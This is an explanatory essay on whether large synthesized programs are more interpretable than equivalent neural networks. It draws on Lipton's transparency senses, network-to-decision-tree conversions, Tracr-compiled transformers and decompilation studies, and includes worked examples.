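# Is a large synthesized program easier to understand than an equivalent neural network?

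## What is being compared, and what would count as understanding it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights during training, and they determine how the finished network behaves. No separate text states what it does. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, fits a set of examples or earns a high score. Both methods produce software that nobody wrote line by line. Some researchers would like to replace networks with synthesized programs because people can read code, and they expect reading it to give an understanding that nobody gets from a table of weights.

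Interpretability researchers, who study how well a reader can understand a model's workings, disagree about whether this still holds when the program is large. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people mean quite different things when they call a program "equivalent" to a network, and they use "understand" even more loosely. An auditor who has a week to check one refused loan needs a different kind of understanding from an engineer who has to predict how the system will behave next year. So a claim that one model is more interpretable than another means little unless it specifies the reader, the task and the time allowed.

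### How a network comes about

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a number called its bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −4, and a bias of 1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and the unit outputs 3. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 8 + 1 = −5, and the unit outputs 0.

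The difficulty comes from the number of weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small network for recognising handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28×28 image, then two layers of 32 units, then ten outputs, one per digit. That makes 25,088 weights into the first layer, 1,024 into the second and 320 into the outputs, or 26,432 in total, not counting biases. After training on 60,000 images, a network of this shape classifies 96.7% of 10,000 new images correctly. Current language models do the same kind of arithmetic in a more elaborate arrangement, with billions of weights.

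Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. When there is no list of right answers, as in a game, training uses a score instead. This is called reinforcement learning, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Nobody picks the individual weights, and none comes with an explanation. Goworek and colleagues report that in a game-playing network trained this way, nearly all the weights are in use and their median size is 0.08.

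### How a synthesized program comes about

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses the standard definition of program synthesis as automatically finding a program, in some programming language, that does what the user wants, as expressed in a specification. In an early example, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues looked for a program to drive a simulated racing car. They first wrote a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. Theirs allowed if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device that corrects an error based on its present size, its recent total and its rate of change. The sketch left the constants and the switching conditions blank.

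To fill in the blanks, they first trained an ordinary network to drive. They then searched for a program whose outputs were close to the network's on a chosen set of situations, trying short program shapes before long ones and tuning the constants for each. Every so often, they drove the car with the best program so far and added the situations it got into to the set, along with what the network would have done in each. Some of these were situations the network would never have reached itself, such as heading for a wall. They stopped searching when the driving score no longer improved.

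The resulting acceleration policy fits in three lines. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise. It then adds 3.97 times the gap between target and actual engine speed, 0.01 times the sum of recent gaps, and 48.79 times the drop in engine speed since the previous reading. A reader can see at a glance that the program uses only two of the 29 available sensors. It completed laps, though Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their programs did not perform as well as the networks.

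More recent work often uses a language model to search for programs. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model varies existing control programs and recombines promising pieces, while an evolutionary procedure keeps the programs that score well.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

The car program imitates a network without matching it exactly, so a reader who understands the program has learned little for certain about the network. How much a reader can learn this way depends on the kind of equivalence between the program and the network.

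A program is *exactly equivalent* to a network if it gives the same output on every possible input, so anything a reader proves about the program's outputs is also true of the network's. It is always easy to write such a program by translating the network's multiplications, additions and ReLUs literally into lines of code, without simplifying anything.

*Fidelity* is the share of tested inputs on which the program and the network agree. If $f$ is the network, $g$ the program and $D$ the distribution the test inputs come from, measured fidelity estimates $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) = g(x)]$, so it depends heavily on $D$. Goworek and colleagues took a network of 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Networks usually get their weights from training, but GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, had written this network's weights directly.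 Two language models then translated the weights into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

That is a fidelity of 100% on the states tested. If those states had been independent random draws, finding no disagreements among them would put the true rate of disagreement below about 6 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. But successive states of a game aren't independent, and even if they were, the bound would cover only states that arise in the same way. The researchers could go further for Astra's network because the units that make its decision always switch fully on or fully off, so the Python matches it even on boards that the game could never produce. A second Breakout network, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, has much smaller weights in the corresponding place, and an exact translation of it into rules holds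 only for boards that can occur in play. Both translations match their networks perfectly in test games, so those games alone can't show this difference.

*Equal accuracy by a different model* is the weakest of the three. The program and the network do the task about equally well, but nobody claims that they do it in the same way or even give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as much as 20% of inputs, if their mistakes never coincide. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code with the help of a language model, to find short Python functions that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The functions are readable and fit the data well, but the researchers present them as hypotheses about the players, explicitly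 not as the true mechanism.

This weak sense of equivalence is often the one that matters in practice. A hospital choosing a risk score needs an accurate model that its staff can read, and it doesn't need to understand a network it could have used instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models relies on this kind of equivalence. Weak equivalence is much less useful to someone who wants to know what an existing network will do.

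### Lipton's senses of transparency

The most widely used analysis of what it means to understand a model is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent".

Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, this means a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton distinguished two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed to compute one output, because the two can be very different. A decision tree, a model made of nested yes/no tests, may have a huge number of nodes even though any one input passes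 through only a few of them.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A tree node that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 has one. Models with heavily processed or anonymous inputs are not decomposable. Even a part that seems easy to explain can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

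Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and synthesized programs mostly lack one too. The search by Verma and colleagues was quite sensitive to the program it started from, and when a language model proposes the code, a large neural network does part of the search. Any transparency a synthesized program has must therefore come from the finished text.

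Lipton's most quoted conclusion, which he drew from simulatability, is that no class of model is interpretable by nature. Human capacity is limited, and although "reasonable time" is subjective, it can stretch by only a few orders of magnitude, so very deep trees or unwieldy rule lists could be *less* transparent than a comparatively compact network. Lipton argued this from human limits and did not measure it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, later measured his two kinds of simulatability as the seconds a computer needs to work out one action and the bytes the whole policy takes up. They first rewrote every policy as plain sequential Python, because library calls hid the arithmetic and made policies of the same class come out nearly alike however many parameters they had. Processor time is only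 a stand-in for human effort, but time and size do vary separately, most clearly in trees, which can be large and still run quickly.

### Five tests of understanding

Lipton asked that anyone who claims interpretability first define it. To compare code with weights, it helps to choose some tasks that a reader who understands a model should be able to do.

The easiest is to *trace one output*, which means following the steps from a particular input to its result. Advocates of programs mention this ability most. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a synthesized program for scheduling jobs. One of its rules multiplies five measurements by fixed coefficients, adds 1.00, and gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if the total is above zero. Users can step through a few conditions like this and see which branch the program took. The paper leaves studies with human subjects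 to future work, so how much users would gain from this is an open question.

Tracing explains an output the model has already produced. A harder test is to *predict behaviour on new inputs* without running the model, especially on inputs unlike those it has already processed. Lipton retells the case of a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. Good test scores would not have revealed the danger, but someone who found this pattern in the model could predict that using it to decide who gets urgent care would deny asthma patients the treatment that had been saving them.

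A reader may also want to know what each part of a model stands for in the world, which is naming interpretability. Structural interpretability is being able to see how the parts fit together, whatever they are called, such as when one value feeds a comparison that chooses between two branches. Code can offer one without the other. In the car program a reader has both, since the sensors have names and the controller is a textbook design. If "RPM" and "TrackPos" were renamed "x17" and "x4", the reader could still see the structure but would no longer know that the program has anything to do with cars. A name can also be wrong, since a program runs the same even if its variable called `risk` tracks something else.

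To *prove a property* is to show that something holds for all inputs of some kind, for instance that a controller never accelerates when an obstacle is near. Verma and colleagues checked several properties of their driving programs with off-the-shelf symbolic tools, and they consider this one of the main advantages of programs. Networks can be checked too. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system is to reach a given outcome, to small network policies. Comparing how easily different kinds of model can be verified is difficult, however. Earlier researchers had called trees more interpretable than networks because verification ran faster on trees, but Kohler and colleagues object that the verification software for the two is very different, so the difference in speed is weak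 evidence about the models. A tool can also complete a proof that no person follows, in which case the reader learns that the property holds but otherwise understands the model no better than before.

Last, a reader who understands a model should be able to *make a correct edit*, changing what needs to change and breaking nothing else. "Programming as Theory Building" (Naur, 1985) argues that a programmer who understands a program has a theory of it. This theory lets the programmer explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is as it is, and respond well to a demand for change, which the text alone does not enable. Naur describes a team that took over another group's compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to extend it. The team had the full annotated text, extensive design notes and access to the original group for advice. In several major cases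 it still proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and the original group saw the problem instantly. This evidence is one person's recollection of industrial practice, with no controls. But the readers were skilled and motivated, and the code was written by people for people, so the conditions were more favourable than they are likely to be for a synthesized program.

### A tree with 10,000 nodes

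These tests can give very different results for the same program. One example is a decision tree with about 10,000 nodes, roughly half of them yes/no questions and half of them leaves, which hold the answers. If the tree is well balanced, any input reaches its leaf after 12 or 13 questions, so a clerk with a printout and a pencil could trace an output in a minute.

The same clerk has almost no chance of saying what the tree does. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that each leaf corresponds to exactly one rule. This tree therefore amounts to some 5,000 rules, each with about a dozen conditions. Reading every node at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, and the clerk would then have to remember them all to answer a question such as "whom does this tree treat worse than their neighbours?" Leo Breiman, who co-invented the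 standard method for growing trees, gave them an A+ for interpretability, but he is very unlikely to have had a tree this large in mind.

Other tests of understanding give different results. A computer can go through all 5,000 paths in an instant, so many properties are easy to prove. Every node tests a named input, so in a sense each part has a meaning, though a block of 300 nodes may not match any concept we have a word for. Editing one leaf is easy, but whether the edit is right depends on what the neighbouring leaves do, and nobody has the overview needed to judge that.

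Even a reader who follows every step of a trace correctly may misjudge which steps mattered. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found that paths through a tree often contain tests that make no difference to the answer. In some trees, paths with these tests cover up to 98% of the possible inputs.

### The two claims

One camp holds that code is readable by construction, because people designed the language before the search began and every operation that can appear in the result already has a known meaning. Verma and colleagues likewise define "interpretable" by the policy language and the sketch. A trained network has no comparable constraint, and a unit may come to respond to any mixture of inputs that happens to lower the error. On this view, size is only a nuisance. Engineers find and repair faults in operating systems too large for anyone to hold in their head, because they can stop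 the execution at any line, inspect a named value and ignore the parts that don't affect it. Naur himself knew of a monitoring system of some 200,000 lines whose specialists diagnosed faults using little more than the annotated text and their own knowledge. A defender of this view has to claim only that large programs are easier to understand than weights, even if they are still hard to understand.

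The opposing camp holds that large code is as opaque as weights, and it can cite the same monitoring system. The specialists who understood its 200,000 lines had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. Other groups kept running into trouble even with documentation and guidance. On this view, the code was intelligible because the specialists had a theory of it in their heads, and nobody has such a theory of a program found by automatic search. All anyone knows about why it has its particular constants and branches is that they scored well, and the same is true of a network's weights. Familiar-looking names don't supply the missing theory. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) observes that replacing them with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged. People who take this view can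 add that a literal translation of a network is already a program, with every operation in it as familiar as multiplication.

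## Does rewriting a network as code make it clearer?

A literal translation is easiest to judge on a network small enough to work through by hand. Take one with two inputs and two ReLU units, which computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and answers yes if $y$ is above 0. A straight-line translation runs from top to bottom, with one conditional for each ReLU:

```
a = x1 + x2 - 1
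if a < 0: a = 0
b = x1 - x2
if b < 0: b = 0
answer = (a - b > 0)
```

This program is exactly equivalent to the network, and every line is easy to follow. But it only spreads the formula over five lines, so working out which inputs get a yes takes a reader as much work as it did with the formula.

Code can also separate the cases. Each ReLU is either "on" (its input is positive) or "off", so two of them have four on/off combinations. Within each combination, $y$ is a plain weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

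```
if x1 + x2 > 1:
    if x1 > x2: answer = (2*x2 - 1 > 0)       # yes when x2 > 0.5
    else:       answer = (x1 + x2 - 1 > 0)    # always yes
else:
    if x1 > x2: answer = (x2 - x1 > 0)        # always no
    else:       answer = (0 > 0)              # always no
```

The comments give the solution of each branch. With both units on, $y$ is $(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 - 1$, which is above 0 when $x_2$ is above 0.5. On the next line, the outer condition ensures that $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive, so the answer is always yes. In the lower half, $y$ is either negative or 0.

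The two branches that can give a yes follow the same rule. In the "always yes" branch, $x_2$ is at least $x_1$ and their sum is above 1, so $x_2$ must be above 0.5 there too. The whole network therefore reduces to "$x_1 + x_2$ is above 1 and $x_2$ is above 0.5".

The simplified version is much clearer. A reader can see, for example, that an input with $x_2 = 0.4$ gets a no however large $x_1$ is, which is hard to spot in the formula or in either program. But the gain came from algebra that someone could have done on the formula without writing any code. The nested layout helped by listing the cases to solve. How much it would help with a larger network depends on how many cases there are.

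### Counting the branches

The length of a straight-line translation grows in proportion to the size of the network. The digit network described earlier has 64 ReLU units, so its translation needs 64 conditionals, along with 26,432 multiplications. One translation of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is 16 million lines long.

A nested translation of a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ branches. The maximum is 1,024 branches for 10 units and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 units.

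Many of these branches may be unreachable because their conditions contradict each other. If one unit is on only when $x_1$ is above 3 and another only when $x_1$ is below 2, no input turns on both. For a single layer with two inputs, the reachable branches are easy to count. Each unit is on at one side of a straight line across the plane and off at the other, so the branches correspond to the regions that the lines cut out. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the $k$-th line passes through at most $k$ regions and splits each of them in two. A hundred units therefore make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}051$ regions. For $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the ceiling is

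$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}.$$

The 5,051 branches are far fewer than $2^{100}$, which is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, but they still make a program about the size of the 10,000-node tree that a clerk with a printout could trace but not understand. The maximum also rises quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, it is about 19 trillion for 100 units, and once there are at least as many inputs as units, it is the full $2^n$. The digit network has far more inputs than units, so the 32 units of its first layer could make up to 4.3 billion regions, which the next layer can divide further. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the general maximum for deep networks is still a power of two.

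### What exact conversions have produced

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to write any neural network as a decision tree with identical outputs, and presented the tree as a way to make networks interpretable. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) later gave a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks, but warned that it is hard to find and store all the regions (sets of inputs on which the network is linear). Aytekin's examples are tiny. A network trained to compute $y = x^2$ gave a tree with 16 leaves, of which 5 remained after Aytekin removed the redundant ones. The tree for a network that separates two interlocking crescents needed 39 parameters, compared with 15 for the network. The tree for an image network with 64 filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer would have at least $2^{64}$ branches.

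Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) had already tried exact conversion in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, using networks with ten hidden units on 20 tasks. They discarded rules with contradictory conditions and pruned the trees. This left between 10 and 282 rules on average, depending on the task, out of 1,024 possible combinations. The pruning may also have removed branches that an input could reach, so these figures are only a rough guide to the number of reachable branches.

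Individual rules from the exact conversion can be hard to read. In one task, the network decides from the blue, green and red values of a pixel whether it shows human skin. One rule from the conversion has 11 conditions, each of which mixes all three colours, such as $-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > -5.23$. Nguyen and colleagues also grew an ordinary decision tree to imitate the network, and its conditions are simpler. One of its rules classifies a pixel as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. But the imitation had a fidelity of about 92% on this task, against 100% for the conversion, and it needed more rules, 48 on average against 29.

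A tree with nodes like these, which test a weighted sum of several inputs, is called "oblique". *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* compares the pieces into which a ReLU network divides its input space to shards, whereas an ordinary tree divides the space into boxes. A shard generally lacks the short description in terms of the inputs that a box has, such as "green at most 157".

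The converted rules also take up more room than the network. The skin network has 56 numbers: 45 weights and 11 biases. The 29 rules have 11 conditions each, and every condition has three coefficients and a threshold, which makes nearly 1,300 numbers. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, explain the difference using a type of network that they built to be equivalent to a tree. In that network, $M$ units can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves because the branches share parameters. In this sense a network is a compressed tree, and converting it means writing out the shared parameters each time they are used.

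The time needed for a full conversion rises accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues' program took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, about 34 minutes for 20 and about 24 days for 30. Each ten extra units multiplied the time by roughly 1,000, as expected if each unit doubles it ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

Later researchers avoided building most of the tree. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) checked before each split whether inputs could reach both sides, and created the branches only if so. They converted each of their controllers for two standard control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole, in under a minute. They proved that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent in their bound is roughly the number of inputs times the number of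 hidden layers. For the pole, with four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 256. For a network with 784 inputs, the exponent is at least about 784, so the bound allows trees far too large to build.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a network into a tree by building only the branches that training examples reach. The tree can't have more leaves than there are examples, so 60,000 digit images would give at most 60,000 leaves. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes, though it could need up to 630 GB of memory. If a combination of on and off units never occurs in the training data, the tree has no branch for it until someone adds one. They also point out that the method has to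 approximate smooth activation functions with straight pieces, and every extra piece adds branches. They describe their trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and instead give users a score for the importance of each input.

### Turning the network into logic gates

Another proposal is to translate the network's arithmetic into logic. Engineers would first quantize the weights, rounding each to one of a few allowed values, such as the eight that 3 bits can represent. They would then replace every multiplication and addition with AND, OR and NOT gates. Each unit in an ordinary network typically connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes it hard to show that one value does not affect another. In the circuit, a weight rounded to zero removes a connection, and anyone can confirm that two values are independent by checking that no path links them. The circuit is exactly equivalent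 only to the rounded network, so someone still has to measure how closely it matches the original.

Some units become much clearer when rewritten as code. Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, that are each 0 or 1. Their weights are 1.9, 1.1 and 0.95, and the unit fires if the weighted sum reaches 1.7. A is enough by itself, and B and C are enough together but not alone. The unit can therefore be rewritten as "A or (B and C)", which gives the same output for all eight possible inputs without any decimals.

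*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) applies this idea to networks with 0/1 inputs and units that switch fully on or off. The method compiles each unit into a small circuit and joins the circuits. A computer may still be unable to answer questions about the combined circuit efficiently, so a second compilation reorganises it to make it "tractable". According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the technique has handled networks with hundreds of inputs.

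Translating a network into logic can also make it harder to understand. In arithmetic, one short condition fully describes a unit that fires when at least 51 of its 100 inputs are on. Written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", the same rule has one entry for every set of 51 inputs, about $10^{29}$ in total. A logic circuit that counts the inputs is far shorter, but the reader has to work out from its gates that it is counting, which was obvious in the arithmetic version.

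Size is a problem here too. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40 simple gates. The digit network adds up more than 26,000 products, so its circuit would need roughly a million gates for the additions alone, though rounding and simplification could remove some. Most wires would carry a single binary digit of some intermediate sum, which is even harder to name than the sum. I expect such a circuit would be hard to understand in a different way from the weights, but better for answering questions about what is connected to what.

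Researchers can avoid translation by training logic gates from the start. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024), each unit takes two inputs and, during training, computes an adjustable blend of the 16 possible logical functions of two bits. After training, each unit keeps only one of those functions. The result may be as accurate as an existing network, but it is a different model rather than a translation.

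### "It is now a decision tree, therefore it is interpretable"

Having an equivalent decision tree is not enough to make a network interpretable, because the conversion theorems also cover networks that nobody understands. Monke and colleagues call trees more interpretable only "if small enough". A converted tree is rarely small, and its nodes test weighted sums instead of single named inputs.

An equivalent program can be easier to understand even though it contains no new information, as the worked example shows. Similarly, long division is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, although the numbers are the same. But equivalence doesn't guarantee clarity, since obfuscation tools make programs harder to read without changing what they do. It is more useful to ask what work a conversion saves the reader. For example, an exact tree conversion can rule out impossible on/off combinations,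 and it multiplies the layers together so that each leaf holds a single formula in terms of the original inputs.

Of the five tests of understanding, proof benefits most from rewriting a network as a tree. Chang and colleagues tried to prove that their controllers would always reach a goal in time. The proofs ran up to 21 times faster on trees than on networks for the car, and up to twice as fast for the pole. They used the same solver for both, which avoids the objection that Kohler and colleagues raised against earlier speed comparisons. They left a fuller comparison with the best network verifiers to future work, and the method soon reached its limits. When they put a whole drive into one formula, even a network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds for drives longer than 38 steps. The equivalent three-leaf tree took that long for drives longer than 64 steps.

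When a network has few inputs, rewriting it as code makes a single output easier to trace, because the reader gets a list of conditions and one final formula instead of layers of arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues can extract the rule for a single input directly from the network, without the whole tree, in 0.0035 seconds on average. With many inputs, tracing becomes harder. In the digit network, the path for one image would contain 64 conditions and ten output formulas, each with a coefficient for all 784 pixels. That is 58,016 coefficients, more than twice the number of weights in the entire network.

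Rewriting a network as code hardly makes its behaviour on new inputs easier to predict unless someone also simplifies the code, as in the worked example. A tree built only from training data is least useful for unusual inputs, where prediction matters most, because it may have no branch for them. Readers also can't learn from the conversion what the parts stand for. For example, $-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R$ is a combination of named colours that has no name itself. The structure can even become harder to see, because a unit that appears once in the network may appear in thousands of branches, with a different formula in each.

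Whether the code is easier to edit than the network depends on the kind of translation. Suppose the owner of the two-unit network wants to raise the threshold on $x_1 + x_2$ from 1 to 1.2 and change nothing else. In the network or the straight-line program, the obvious edit is to replace the 1 in $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ with 1.2, but this also raises the other threshold, so that $x_2$ now has to be above 0.6. In the nested program, she can change the outer condition without moving the other threshold, because the conversion writes out separately what the network computes with shared numbers. In a tree with thousands of branches, however, this separation means that she may have to repeat a general correction in most of them, and she has to work out which ones.

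## What do networks compiled from readable programs show?

Someone who translates a trained network into code has no known correct program to check the result against. If the result is unreadable, the network may contain no simpler program, or the translation may have missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by writing a short readable program and compiling it into weights. They then know what the network computes and how, and can check how much of that a reader could still find in the weights.

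### A language with the operations of a transformer

The programs in this work are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program works on sequences that have one value per position. It starts with two sequences: `tokens`, the items of the input (single letters in the example below), and `indices`, their positions.

An *elementwise* operation changes each value in place, for instance by adding 1. *Select* compares every position with every other position and records in a grid of 1s and 0s which pairs meet some condition. For each position, *aggregate* averages the values at the positions marked 1 in that position's row of the grid.

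Each RASP operation has a counterpart in a transformer. Elementwise operations correspond to feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head, which brings in information from other positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

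```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the string "xacx", it gives the following values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions marked by `prevs` | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the letter "c", for example, `prevs` marks the first three positions. The values of `is_x` there are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3.

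### From three lines to weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into working transformers. It takes six steps, which for this program go as follows:

1. Tracr turns the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` go in, each operation is a node, and `frac_prevs` comes out.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which requires a fixed alphabet and a maximum length. For strings of up to four letters, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
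3. It translates the operations separately. `is_x` becomes a small feed-forward layer, and the select and aggregate lines together become one attention head.
4. It puts these blocks in order. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, starting with attention. The head needs `is_x` as an input, so it has to go in the second attention layer. The network ends up with four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.
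5. It gives every variable a place in the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that all layers can read and add to. Here the list has 14 entries. Twelve of them describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.
6. It fills in the weight matrices, so that each layer reads from and writes to the right entries.

An attention head normally gives each pair of positions a score, raises $e$ to that score, and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. To imitate the grid of 1s and 0s, Tracr sets the score to about 100 for a marked pair and 0 for an unmarked one. At the letter "c" in "xacx", the three marked positions get almost exactly a third each, and the last letter gets about $10^{-44}$. The head uses these shares to average `is_x` and writes 1/3 into the entry for `frac_prevs`.

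### What a reader of the weights has lost

For inputs up to the maximum length, the weights compute the same thing as the three lines, apart from tiny rounding errors. Before the last step, Tracr works with an intermediate version of the network in which every entry of the residual stream has a label, such as `is_x`. But the finished matrices contain only numbers, so a reader without the labels has to work out what each entry of the residual stream means.

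That isn't very hard for this network, because a reader could run a few strings through it and notice that one entry is 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the layout makes their networks easy to interpret. It also helps that the reader still knows which input is the letter "x". If the inputs had lost their names, like the renamed sensors of the car program, no experiment on the weights could recover them.

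The encoding is much easier to hide than the names. Suppose the entries for `is_x` and `frac_prevs` have values $p$ and $q$, and someone stores $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(q-p)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, adjusting the matrices to keep the output the same. At the last "x" in "xacx", $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 1/2, so the two entries are now 1.06 and −0.35. Neither number stands for anything in the program. The change rotates a pair of axes by 45 degrees, which a reader who knew the angle could undo at once. Without the angle, the reader has to search for directions that make sense, and a large network has vastly more directions to try than entries.

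### Squeezing the variables together

Superposition further complicates trained networks. They store more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Lindner and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by compressing the 14 entries into a shorter list. They trained one matrix to compress the entries, had every layer read and write through it, and left the other weights unchanged. The training penalised wrong outputs and any departure from the original network's values after each layer.

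Six entries were enough for the network to work essentially as well as before. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with eight to see what had happened to the variables. `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input entry for the letter "x" had mostly kept their own directions, though `is_x` partly overlapped with the entry for "x", which carries nearly the same information. The network had dropped the entries for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and the directions for positions now overlapped. In one sense this network is simpler than the original, because it has dropped everything irrelevant, but it is harder to read. Lindner and colleagues could find the variables only because they already knew what they were.

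The network compiled from a program for sorting numbers changed more when it was compressed. The program counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, and uses the count as the number's new position. The original network stores this position as a row of entries with a single 1 among 0s. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the values after its layers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. It had apparently replaced the row of entries with a single number. The compiler's labels for those entries would then no longer apply, even though the training had penalised this kind of change.

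This matters for attempts to avoid the loss by keeping an explanation alongside the weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), coding agents start from written explanations and produce weights that implement them. The explanation therefore exists from the beginning, but anyone who trains the network further would have to check that it still applies.

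### Getting the source back

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer, adapted from a speech-to-text design, to recover a program's source code from the weights of its compiled network. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr. On a separate set of 1,000 programs, 73% of the transformer's outputs were equivalent to the original program.

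"Equivalent" here means only that the outputs match, and just 26% of the answers were identical to the original program. Another 18% ran but computed something else, and 9% did not compile. A user can still detect many of the wrong answers by running the recovered program and the network on the same strings and comparing their outputs.

Matching outputs is a fairly lenient test for programs like these, because the decompiler can produce a program that behaves correctly but differs from the original. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their random programs on 1,000 inputs and found that about 60% behaved the same as at least one other program in the sample, although only about 5% were duplicates as text.

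Identical text, on the other hand, is too strict a test. In one case the original and recovered programs differed only in that one took the absolute value of $x$ and the other replaced negative values with 0. In that program $x$ was a count, which can't be negative, so the two operations always agreed. Tracr compiles an operation of this kind into a lookup table of the values that can occur, and two versions with the same table can end up as the same weights. A reader then can't tell from the weights which version the programmer wrote, but hardly needs to know that to understand the network.

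Other differences between programs with the same outputs do survive in the weights. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". One uses a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current letter is "b", then combines the answers. The programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters made from "a" and "b", but their compiled networks work differently inside. If a decompiler returned the joint rule for the network with two separate checks, its answer would count as equivalent, even though an engineer who wanted to change only the check for "a" would look for it in the wrong place. The share of cases in which Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler recovered the actual mechanism is therefore between 26% and 73%.

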